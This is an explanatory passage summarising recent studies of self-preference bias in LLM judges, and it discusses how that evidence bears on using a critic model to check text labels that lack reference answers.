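Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question whether models favour their own work at all. A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer. To separate the two explanations, they took cases in which a judge had preferred, or might have preferred, its own inferior answer to a better one, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge had been favouring its own work, its preference for the inferior answer should drop.

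The apparent self-preference usually dropped only a little when the judge assessed another model's answer instead of its own. On a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, for example, the largest Qwen2.5 model gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being the better answer, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 19-point difference could come from favouritism. Across all the experiments, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the judge assessed another model's answer. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

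The remaining 10.4% of apparent self-preference is an average, and the share was higher on tasks closer to interpretive labelling. It was about 17% for translation, 21% for following open-ended instructions and 32% for truthfulness, compared with 11% for maths and programming. The first three tasks are more subjective, and their reference labels came from other language models, so their figures are less certain. The judges were also older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

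Models differ in whether they favour their own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models compare answers of roughly equal quality. Eight favoured their own text, nine favoured other models' text and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43% for comparable answers by others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had judged which answers were equally good, so a model with different standards could appear biased for or against its own answers.

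#### What this means for a label without a right answer

For a researcher without reference labels, a wrong label does the same damage whether the critic keeps it because it favours its own labels or because it can't detect the mistake. But the remedy depends on the cause. If favouritism were the main problem, using a different model as the critic would solve much of it. The results of Roytburg and colleagues suggest that this would often fail, because the judges accepted other models' wrong answers nearly as often as their own. A different critic helps only if it interprets the difficult texts more accurately than the labeller, and a researcher needs some trusted labels to find that out.

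Favouritism may also be weaker for labels than for the long answers in these studies. A single word such as "yes" has no style for a model to recognise, although the written reasons given with it might have one. In the study of maths tutoring, models that reviewed their own labels improved more on average than models that reviewed each other's, which would be surprising if favouritism were the main obstacle.

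Researchers can adapt the swap to uncoded texts. They could give the critic the model's label for a speech with a supporting reason, and in a separate request give it the opposite label with an equally fluent reason. If the critic approves both, its approval is not evidence for either label. A critic that rejects only the opposite label has passed a harder test, but it may still share the labeller's misreading of the speech.
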